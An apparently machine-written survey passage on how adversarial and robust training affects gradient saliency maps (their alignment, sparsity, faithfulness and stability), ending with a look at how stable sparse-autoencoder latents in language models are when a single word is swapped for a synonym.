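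Adversarially trained segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, also have gradients that people can read. In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) trained such networks and used their gradients to fill in missing parts of photographs with plausible content.

### Distance from the decision boundary

People ignore very small changes to pixels, and adversarial training forces a network to do the same. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the network therefore ends up relying on features that people also use. This is plausible but does not explain why the gradient in particular should look like the image.

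Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give a geometric answer, which is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier computes the score z·x and chooses between two classes by its sign. The gradient is z at every input. To change the answer, a perturbation e must bring the score to zero, so z·e must equal −z·x. The shortest such perturbation points along z, and its length is

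ρ(x) = |x·z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos(angle between x and z)|

The distance to the decision boundary, ρ, is therefore largest when the gradient points in the same direction as the image. For example, the two-pixel image (3, 4) has length 5. If the gradient z is (3, 4), it is parallel to the image, and an attacker needs a perturbation of length 5 to reach the boundary. If z is (2, −1), the gradient and the image are about 80 degrees apart, and the perturbation (−0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.89, is enough.

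Adding a constant b to the score breaks the equality. The distance to the boundary becomes |x·z + b|/‖z‖, so a classifier can be robust without any alignment. For the image (3, 4), the score 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 10 has a gradient perpendicular to the image, but the boundary is still 2 units away.

The same reasoning applies within each linear region of a ReLU network. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the top class's score and that of its nearest competitor. The difference itself equals x·g + β, where β collects the effect of all the biases in the network. If the network stayed linear as far as the boundary, the distance would satisfy

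ρ ≤ |x·g|/‖g‖ + |β|/‖g‖

A network with a large distance must therefore have either a gradient that aligns with the image or a large bias term, but an aligned gradient does not guarantee a large distance.

Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship by training networks with gradient penalties of different strengths and measuring how large a perturbation it took to fool each one. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median perturbation size. On MNIST it also rose, but then leveled off.

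Alignment with the image is a rough measure of readability. Etmann and colleagues note that alignment depends on how the image is encoded. In MNIST, black pixels have a value of 0, so a gradient that marks the absence of a stroke adds nothing to x·g but still increases ‖g‖. A gradient identical to the photograph would be perfectly aligned, but it would highlight the background as much as the object.

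### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) starts from the geometry of the data. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and almost all combinations of values look like static. Realistic images occupy a thin curved surface in the space of all combinations, called the data manifold. A small move along this surface gives another realistic image, perhaps one in which a dog's head is slightly turned, while a move off it adds something that no photograph would contain.

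The gradient at an image x splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Suppose that realistic images near x vary in only 100 of the 3,072 directions. A gradient in a random direction would then have about 97% of its squared length off the manifold and would look like noise. A gradient that lies along the manifold shows a realistic change to the image, which a person can recognize.

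Srinivas and colleagues call a network off-manifold robust if noise perpendicular to the manifold changes its output much less than noise in all directions does. They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to having a gradient along the manifold. The reason is short. For Gaussian noise u with a small standard deviation σ, the output changes by about ∇f·u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the perpendicular part of the noise remains, the average square is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the perpendicular part of the gradient. The ratio of the two is

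‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. The theorem thus describes one property in two ways. The explanation depends on why robust training would reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular.

Robust training methods don't know where the manifold is. A gradient penalty, for example, treats all directions alike:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

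The training images all lie on the manifold, so the network has to respond to changes along it to tell them apart. Shrinking ∇f_on therefore makes classification harder, but shrinking ∇f_off does not, so training should remove the off-manifold part first. This holds exactly for linear models trained with weight decay, because their weights end up as combinations of the training inputs and have no component perpendicular to them.

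### The gradient of the best possible classifier

A gradient along the manifold could still highlight the wrong thing, such as the grass behind a dog. Srinivas and colleagues address this by comparing robust networks with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error because it knows the true distribution of images in each class. If all classes are equally common, its probability for class i is

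p(i | x) = p(x | i) / Σⱼ p(x | j)

and the gradient of the logarithm is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · ∇log p(x | j)

If the background is independent of both the class and the object, it makes the same contribution to ∇log p(x | j) for every class j. These contributions cancel because the probabilities p(j | x) sum to 1. The gradient is therefore zero on the background and highlights only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. Srinivas and colleagues call these parts the signal and the rest the distractor. They hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the manifold of the signal.

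Some tasks have no distinction between signal and distractor. If boats usually appear on water, the water is evidence for "boat", and even the best classifier's gradient would highlight it. When a task has many varied classes, nearly every part of an image can carry some information about the label.

### Weak, moderate and excessive robustness

To test these ideas, Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and L2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They added random noise either along the manifold or perpendicular to it and measured how much the ResNets' outputs changed.

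All the methods went through three stages as their strength increased:

- With weak regularization, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. Their gradients looked like noise.
- With moderate regularization, off-manifold sensitivity fell below on-manifold sensitivity, which had hardly changed. Accuracy was still high, and the gradients were readable. Srinivas and colleagues call this regime Bayes-aligned.
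- With excessive regularization, the networks also stopped responding to changes along the manifold. Accuracy fell steeply, and the gradients became less readable again.

Readability was measured with a program instead of by eye. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, estimated the score ∇log p(x | y), the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. LPIPS, which uses another network's activations to measure visual similarity, then compared this direction with the classifier's gradient. As regularization got stronger, the similarity rose, peaked at moderate strength and then declined. The same happened on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

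These results fit those of Aggarwal and colleagues. If training removes off-manifold sensitivity first, a small bound should be enough to make gradients readable, with little loss of accuracy. Distance from the boundary does not explain the decline at the end, when networks become more robust but their gradients become less readable. Etmann and colleagues saw no such decline, but they compared gradients with the image itself, so the two experiments measure different things.

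The LPIPS comparison is an imperfect test of the hypothesis because the score describes the whole image, including the background, while the hypothesis is that readable gradients highlight only the signal. A separate experiment tested this distinction by adding the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in deep networks.

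### Does training for readable gradients make a network robust?

If robust training makes gradients readable, the reverse might also hold. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks on unperturbed images with the objective

L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g(x, c))]

The sum runs over all classes. The gradient of each class score, ∇f_c, should point in the same direction as a target g(x, c), which shows how to change the image x to make it look more like class c. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, not its size, because shrinking gradients is already known to improve robustness.

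No dataset comes with such targets, so Ganz and colleagues constructed them in several ways. The simplest is r − x, which points from the image x to a representative r of class c. They tried one arbitrary training image per class, the average image of the class, and the image of the class nearest to x. A more principled target comes from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

∇log p(c | x) = ∇log p(x | c) − ∇log p(x)

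and a diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right, once with the class label and once without it.

The table shows the results for the diffusion targets. Each cell gives the percentage of images classified correctly when unchanged, under an L2 attack of length 0.5, and under an L∞ attack of 8/255 (4/255 for STL-10). The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

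| Network and dataset | Standard | Diffusion targets | Adversarial, L2 | Adversarial, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94 / 0 / 0 | 79 / 55 / 24 | 87 / 61 / 20 | 82 / 57 / 38 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81 / 1 / 0 | 86 / 61 / 22 | 73 / 43 / 8 | 62 / 43 / 25 |
| ResNet-18, STL-10 | 83 / 0 / 0 | 75 / 66 / 44 | 55 / 46 / 23 | 55 / 46 / 28 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74 / 0 / 0 | 56 / 29 / 8 | 58 / 31 / 8 | 53 / 26 / 15 |

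Training for aligned gradients made every network far more robust than standard training did, although it used no perturbed images. It clearly beat adversarial training on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labeled training images. On CIFAR-10, a larger λ made the ResNet's gradients more aligned and its predictions more robust. Adding the penalty to existing adversarial training methods raised robustness by one to five points.

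The new objective compares less favorably with adversarial training on the ResNet for CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 15 points, more than either kind of adversarial training did. The comparison on the vision transformer is weak because adversarial training works poorly on transformers trained from scratch on small datasets. Ganz and colleagues checked the alignment by eye and used no images larger than 96 by 96 pixels.

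It is also unclear whether readability itself caused the robustness. With a single arbitrary image per class as the target, the ResNet still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the L2 attack. If r is the target image for a class, a function whose gradient is r − x everywhere is −½‖x − r‖², which scores an image x by its distance to r. The difference between the scores for two classes is linear in x, so it has no curvature. Training toward these targets therefore encourages a smoother network, whether or not people can read its gradients. The network cannot match the targets exactly, since a linear classifier would do much worse than the network's 79% on unchanged images. An experiment with targets that are equally smooth but meaningless to people would help separate the effect of readability from that of smoothness.

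### Why L∞ training gives sparse maps

Adversarial training against L∞ perturbations also concentrates attribution on fewer pixels. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved this for the IG scores of one-layer networks, including logistic regression.

A linear score w·x shows the mechanism. An attacker with an L∞ bound of ε can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, so training against this attacker works much like adding an L1 penalty on the weights. An L1 penalty pushes every weight toward zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so weights that contribute little end up at exactly zero. An attacker with an L2 bound of ε can lower the score by only ε‖w‖₂. The corresponding push on each weight is proportional to its size, so it fades as the weight shrinks and few weights reach zero. In a linear model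 the gradient is w, and the IG score of pixel i with a black baseline is wᵢxᵢ, so sparse weights make both maps sparse.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Its theorem concerns the limit in which the number of training examples and the width of the network grow while the bound ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. Among classifiers with the lowest possible error, training in this limit selects one that minimizes the sum of the average ‖∇f(x)‖₁ and a measure of the network's complexity. With an L2 bound, ‖∇f(x)‖₂ replaces ‖∇f(x)‖₁. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches the usual objective only for certain loss functions.

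Their experiments used deeper networks: an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a published set of ResNet-50 networks from 2020 on ImageNet. Larger bounds gave gradients with a smaller L1 norm and more entries close to zero. This alone is weak evidence, because shrinking a whole gradient also moves more of its entries below a fixed threshold. But Hoyer sparsity also rose, and it ignores overall scale because it depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. In a further test, neither L2 adversarial training nor weight decay raised Hoyer sparsity, as the theory predicts.

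Networks trained with L2 bounds also have readable gradients, but without the extra sparsity, so sparsity and readability are separate effects. *Robust Explainability (2021)*, a tutorial on attribution methods, describes an earlier comparison in which L2-trained networks were better at emphasizing important features and L∞-trained networks were better at identifying unimportant ones.

Lunk and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser and more stable when the input changes, but can make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output.

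### The cost in accuracy

An example by Tsipras and colleagues shows how a sparse map and a loss of accuracy can have the same cause. The task is to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99% of the time.

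An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 shifts the mean of every weak feature from 0.04y to −0.04y, so the average of the weak features points to the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, because its values are +1 and −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that standard training of a linear classifier gives an accuracy above 99% without the attack and below 1% with it. Adversarial training gives 95% in both cases, because the classifier relies only on the strong feature. Its attribution map therefore has one bright entry, while the map of a classifier that averages the weak features has 10,000 faint ones.

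No method can avoid this trade-off in the example. A classifier with an error rate of at most δ on unchanged inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one that is 99% accurate on unchanged inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself. Real image datasets may not have such a limit, because people recognize objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes to pixels.

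The accuracy lost to adversarial training varies widely. In Ganz and colleagues' results, L∞ adversarial training lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on unchanged images by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, while L2 training lowered it by 7 and 16 points. In Sandoval-Segura's segmentation experiments, the better of two adversarially trained networks labeled 88% of pixels correctly, compared with 91% for a standard one, but the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 61% to 32%. Some of that loss occurred because limited computing power ended the training early.

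Adversarial training can raise accuracy when there is little training data. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on MNIST, where the perturbed images acted as extra training examples. The benefit disappeared as the training set grew. Not every small dataset benefits, since adversarial training lowered accuracy by 28 points on STL-10.

Making gradients readable takes less of a sacrifice in accuracy than making predictions robust. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, adversarial training with a perturbation bound of 1/255 produced readable gradients with no loss of accuracy. Lunk and colleagues found that small bounds made gradients sparser while accuracy stayed close to that of standard training.

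Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether a small bound helps a network locate objects. They trained ResNet-50 networks to identify bird species, without giving them any boxes, and then used heat maps to draw a box around each bird. The standard network identified 81% of the birds and placed the box correctly for 60%. With the smallest bound, the network identified 79% and placed the box correctly for 78%. With the largest of the three bounds, both figures were 70%.

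## Are the stabilized explanations still faithful?

A stable map can mislead in two ways. Smoothing the explanation after training produces a map of an averaged function, but the original network still makes the predictions. Retraining the network may produce a map that describes the new network exactly but reveals little about the old one.

### Explaining another function or changing the model

The function max(x₁, x₂) has gradient (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99), but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 returns (0.53, 0.47), which gives almost half the credit to x₂, an input with no local effect. This map is correct for the averaged function, which responds to both inputs, but not for the function in use.

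Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this discrepancy the explanation gap. They define it as the squared distance between the gradients of the original function and its smooth substitute, summed over the data, so a plain gradient always has a gap of zero. At the one point in the example, the gap is 0.47² + 0.47², or about 0.45, while the gradient has a squared length of 1.

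Most explanation methods leave the substituted function implicit, so the study estimates the gap indirectly. It computes the average spatial frequency of each map, which is high for speckled maps and low for maps with broad, smooth regions, and compares it with that of the plain gradient. For a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained the same architecture with softplus at β = 0.9. The plain gradient of that network had a frequency of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network, and applying SmoothGrad to it produced a gap of only 0.005.

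This estimate measures how much fine detail a method removes, but not whether the remaining scores are in the right place. Shifting a map sideways doesn't change its frequency, so a map that moved from the dog to the grass beside it could have an estimated gap of zero.

The softplus network's zero gap also doesn't measure how faithful its map is to the ReLU network. Two networks can make the same prediction for different reasons. In an example by Tsipras and colleagues, one classifier relies on a single strong feature and another on many weak ones, so a map of the first doesn't explain why the second made a decision. Robust training therefore suits a developer who can deploy the robust network, but not an auditor examining a network already in use. Smoothing likewise causes no loss of faithfulness when the smoothed function is the one deployed. In randomized smoothing, the averaged function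 makes the predictions, so its gradient explains the right function.

### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

To study the trade-off, researchers need separate measures of faithfulness and stability. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure faithfulness by treating the explanation as a prediction. If Φ(x) is the map and I is a random change subtracted from the input, the map predicts that the output will fall by I·Φ(x). Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

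INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a distance r of the input:

SENS(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Lower is better for both.

Infidelity depends on which changes I the user chooses. For tiny changes to one pixel at a time, Yeh and colleagues show that the best possible map is the plain gradient. For a single fixed change from the input to a baseline, the best maps are those whose scores, multiplied by the change, satisfy completeness. In general, minimizing infidelity is a least-squares problem with the solution

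Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))]

Suppose I is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The first factor is then 1/σ², and integration by parts turns the second into σ² · E[∇f(x − I)]. Their product is E[∇f(x − I)], the SmoothGrad map with the same σ and infinitely many samples. By this measure, SmoothGrad is the most faithful map possible for changes of that size.

For the maximum at (1.00, 0.99), the table gives the infidelity of the plain gradient, (1, 0), and of the smoothed map, (0.53, 0.47), under Gaussian changes of three sizes.

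| Standard deviation of the change | Plain gradient | Smoothed map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Almost 0 | 0.00000045 |
| 0.01 | 0.000028 | 0.000027 |
| 0.1 | 0.0089 | 0.0045 |

The gradient better predicts the effects of input changes much smaller than the 0.01 gap between the two inputs, and the smoothed map better predicts the effects of much larger ones. Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness therefore depends on the size of the changes whose effects the map should predict.

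### When smoothing lowers both

Yeh and colleagues prove one theorem for each measure. In the first, the maximum sensitivity of a smoothed map is at most the average sensitivity of the original map over the neighborhood. Smoothing lowers sensitivity near a crease but can raise it elsewhere. At (1.00, 0.80), the gradient of the maximum stays at (1, 0) for any move of up to 0.01, so its sensitivity is zero. The SmoothGrad map with σ = 0.1 changes by about 0.02 because some of its noisy samples fall across the crease.

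The second theorem concerns infidelity. Let Δ(x) = f(x) − f(x − I) be the true change in the output at x, and let z be a random neighbor of x, drawn from the distribution used for smoothing. Two ratios matter:

C₁ = E[(Δ(z) − Δ(x))²] / E[(I·Φ(z) − Δ(x))²]

C₂ = E_I[(E_z[I·Φ(z) − Δ(x)])²] / E[(I·Φ(z) − Δ(x))²]

Each is taken at the input x where it is largest. C₁ is small when the function's response varies little across the neighborhood compared with the errors of the neighbors' maps. C₂ is small when those errors have opposite signs and cancel in the average. The infidelity of the smoothed map is then at most

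C₂/(1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original map over the neighborhood. Smoothing is guaranteed to help, compared with that average, if C₂ is below 1 − 2√C₁. For example, if C₁ is 0.04, C₂ must be below 0.6. The theorem is stated for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the denominator is zero at 1/4 and negative above it, so the bound is meaningful only below 1/4. The ratios are also worst cases over all inputs, which makes them hard to compute for a real network.

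In experiments, smoothing usually lowered both maximum sensitivity and infidelity. Each cell below gives the two values in that order, for maps multiplied by the image. The changes used to measure infidelity removed square patches from the image, and the last row is for the map that minimizes infidelity for exactly these changes.

| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 / 2.38 | 1.15 / 15.99 | 1.16 / 0.25 |
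| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 / 1.89 | 1.15 / 13.94 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| IG | 0.47 / 1.88 | 1.08 / 16.03 | 0.93 / 0.24 |
| IG, smoothed | 0.26 / 1.72 | 0.90 / 15.90 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
| Lowest infidelity | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 2.27 | 1.33 / 0.04 |

On ImageNet, smoothing halved the sensitivity but barely changed the infidelity. Modest smoothing can thus improve both measures, but the map with by far the lowest infidelity was also the least stable.

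Yeh and colleagues also tested whether lower infidelity helps people tell what a network relies on. They trained two networks on pictures of birds and frogs with captions, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw the maps and guessed which part the network used. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but correct guesses rose only from 47% to 50%, which is chance level and a difference of one guess out of 32. The map that minimized infidelity led to 88% correct guesses, but its perturbations removed exactly the two parts that people had to choose between.

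Yeh and colleagues ran a version of the 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues, replacing the last layer of an ImageNet network with random weights. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the maps before and after was 0.57 for the gradient and 0.62 for SmoothGrad, so smoothing made the map slightly less dependent on what the last layer had learned.

### Does robustness cost faithfulness?

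Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". They prove that combining a non-robust model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, argue that it can arise with any model, and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

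Tan and Tian's result that smoothing can reduce faithfulness is compatible with the one by Yeh and colleagues, who give conditions under which smoothing increases it. In the example of the maximum, smoothing the same map at the same point reduces or increases its faithfulness, depending on the size of the changes.

Other studies reach a trade-off by using the original gradient as the standard. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) proves that stronger smoothing makes maps more stable when the randomness of training changes, but also less faithful to the plain gradient. A short expansion shows why the cost starts small. For a smooth function f,

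E[∇f(x + ε)] ≈ ∇f(x) + (σ²/2) · ∇(tr H(x))

where tr H is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. If the curvature is the same everywhere, the second term vanishes and smoothing leaves the map unchanged, but then it doesn't make the map any more stable either. Smoothing can stabilize a map only where it also alters it. The alteration grows with the square of σ as long as σ is small. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* also reports a trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of saliency maps, based on a quadratic approximation of the network.

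Changing the network avoids this conflict. For a small change I, the gradient's prediction error is half of IᵀHI, so with Gaussian changes of standard deviation s its infidelity is about

(s⁴/4) · ((tr H)² + 2‖H‖_F²)

A large Hessian makes a gradient map both unstable and a poor predictor of changes in the model's output, so training that lowers ‖H‖ improves both stability and fidelity. This agrees with the "free" half of Tan and Tian's argument. Yeh and colleagues also report lower sensitivity and infidelity after adversarial training.

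Infidelity scores are hard to compare across networks because they depend on the scale of the outputs. If one network's outputs and gradients are half as large as another's, its infidelity is a quarter as large, even though its map is just as good relative to its outputs. Robust training often makes outputs less responsive, so part of the improvement in infidelity may come from this change in scale. Dividing infidelity by the average squared change in the output would remove the effect.

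### Removing pixels and retraining

In tests that delete the highest-ranked pixels, a network trained on complete photographs may fail simply because it has never seen one with missing pixels. To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the result, and measures that network's accuracy. Many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

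Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) adapted the test to compare standard and robust networks in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient and made two versions of each dataset, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked. If gradients mark useful pixels, a network retrained on the first version should be more accurate than one retrained on the second. The gradients of adversarially trained networks passed this test on four image datasets, but those of standard networks could fail it badly.

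Nobody knows for certain which pixels are relevant in real photographs, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, one containing a digit and the other a pattern that carries no information about the label. The digit can be in either position. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks concentrated on the digit. When the digit was always in the same position, the standard network's gradients no longer highlighted the other block. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the uninformative block feature leakage, because features that matter in other images show up in the map of this one. They also proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

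These gradients still correctly measure sensitivity. A network that has to find a digit in either block must respond to pen strokes in both, so adding a stroke to the uninformative block could change its output. But sensitivity to a pixel does not show that the pixel supported the decision. Adversarial training makes the gradients a better guide to which pixels did by producing a network that is insensitive to small changes in the uninformative block, but it does not correct the standard network's map.

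Retraining has its own weakness, because the new network can learn from pixels that the original ignored. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues traced many of ROAR's poor scores to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with strongly negative attributions stay in the image, and these can lie on the object. For example, if a pixel raises the score for "kite" by 1 and the scores for all other classes by 2, it lowers the probability of "kite" and gets a negative attribution. After ROAR removes 90% of the pixels, the remaining negative ones may still trace the kite's outline, and the retrained network can learn to recognize it. Shah and colleagues avoided this particular problem by ranking pixels by the absolute values of their attributions.

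Cai and colleagues propose two tests that need less computation because they retrain only the network's final layer. One keeps the highest-scoring pixels, and the other removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves as the share of deleted pixels rises from 10% to 90%. A higher value is better, and a map that ranks pixels at random should score about zero.

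| Network and dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | IG, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 | not tested |
| EfficientNet-B0, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 | not tested |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

Smoothing raised the score in every comparison. The largest gain was for IG on Swin-T, a vision transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions cancel along IG's straight path, and illustrate this with f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². The gradient is zero along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG gives both inputs an attribution of 0, although setting either one back to 0 would change the output by 1. Adding noise moves the path off this line.

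The tests delete at least a tenth of the image, so these results favor smoothing for large changes but provide little evidence about sensitivity to small ones. Cai and colleagues also did not choose their tests independently of the ranking. They expected from theory that IG would beat SmoothGrad and that SmoothGrad would beat the plain gradient, and they took agreement with this order as support for their tests.

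SmoothGrad usually came last in the fidelity tests by Myana and colleagues. However, they did not test the plain gradient, so their results cannot show whether smoothing increased or reduced fidelity.

### A map can be readable and stable but unrelated to the decision

Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a problem with explaining raw class scores. Softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

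pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities don't change for any input. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore have completely different saliency maps when the maps are based on score gradients.

For example, let r be a picture of a cat, and add g(x) = c · (r·x) to every class score, where c is a large constant. The gradient of g is c · r at every input, so the map for any photograph looks like the cat. Because g is linear, it adds no curvature, and with a large c an attacker can hardly change how the map looks. The map is readable and stable, but it does not explain the network's choice between classes.

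The shared function cancels in a probability, its logarithm, or the difference between two scores, so explaining any of these avoids the problem. The original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is still affected because it uses the score of a single class. Standard training does not constrain the shared function, because its loss depends only on the probabilities.

If gradients could be arbitrary, why do those of trained networks have any visible structure? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. The gradient of a score would then point toward more typical images of its class. To test this, they trained networks to match the data distribution more closely, which made the gradients more structured. Training networks to match it less closely had the opposite effect. If their explanation is right, a readable map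 may show what the network has learned about cats in general, which can differ from what made it answer "cat" for a particular photograph. Srinivas and colleagues likewise warn that judging methods by visual quality has encouraged striking maps that are independent of the model's behavior.

### When a neighborhood average is the right answer

Defenders of smoothing can reply that people rarely need the exact gradient at one point. A scanner never produces the same image twice, and a doctor wants to know which region matters for scans like this one. If the two inputs of the maximum are measurements with an error of 0.1, either could be larger, and a map of (0.53, 0.47) reflects that uncertainty better than (1, 0).

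*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) gives this reply some experimental support. Its stabilizing procedure, MeTFA, slightly lowered the standard faithfulness scores of some explanation methods but significantly raised scores on new "robust" versions of the same metrics. The paper suggests that unstabilized explanations may overfit to artifacts, much as some classifiers are more accurate on clean images but fail when noise is added. Since the robust metrics were designed to reward what MeTFA provides, the improvement shows that MeTFA works as intended, but not that users should prefer the robust metrics.

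The reply is strongest when the neighborhood matches real variation. SmoothGrad averages over copies of the image with added random noise, while a doctor would care about a second scan of the same patient. Its usual noise level was also chosen because it gave the best-looking maps, not by measuring the error of any camera or scanner. For some purposes, any average is unsuitable. If a lender's model uses the higher of two incomes, an applicant who asks which income determined the score should be told that one, even if the other was almost as high.

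Researchers still disagree about whether stability is evidence of faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, because without robustness several conflicting accounts of the same behavior can coexist. The cat-shaped map shows that stable explanations are not always faithful, but stability can still help rule out accounts that depend on noise.

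*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives experimental evidence for treating robustness and faithfulness separately. It tests several training penalties meant to steer image classifiers away from shortcuts, such as a background that correlates with the label. One penalty made predictions more robust to a change in the shortcut and shifted the network's reliance toward the object, but lowered the fidelity of its explanations. Others improved the fidelity of gradient-based maps, though they made the maps look plausible more consistently than they made them faithful. These results show that a network can come to rely on better evidence while its explanations become less accurate. They do not directly test whether stable maps are faithful, because the experiments measure the robustness of predictions rather than explanations.

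## Can the same defenses steady the activations of dictionary features?

A saliency map scores every pixel, and the defenses described so far keep those scores steady. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead gives a short list of the latents active on a word. Activation stability means the same latents stay on the list when the input changes slightly. It concerns a single trained SAE, so it is separate from whether two training runs learn the same dictionary.

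### The effect of one synonym

Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 variants of each sentence, replacing one word with a synonym each time. They then measured how many of the most active latents each variant shared with the original, comparing about as many latents as are active on one input. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and the Llama SAE uses TopK.

| Model | Latents in the SAE | Overlap after one synonym |
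|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

Swapping one word for a synonym therefore replaced between a quarter and a third of the most active latents. The larger dictionary was slightly less stable on both Gemma models. These figures may make the codes look more stable than they are. Li and colleagues added the words "The previous sentence is about" to every input and read the code at the end, so latents that respond to this shared ending can stay active regardless of the sentence before it. On the other hand, some of the turnover is correct, because a latent that represents the word "buy" should switch off when "purchase" replaces it. The sentences were also short, typically 5 to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so one word is a sizable part of the input.

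For each sentence, Li and colleagues also tracked individual latents, five with the highest activations to see whether a synonym would switch them off, and five with the lowest to see whether it would switch them on. None switched in any of the five SAEs. Adversarially chosen words, however, cut the overlap to roughly 20% to 30% and switched many individual latents.

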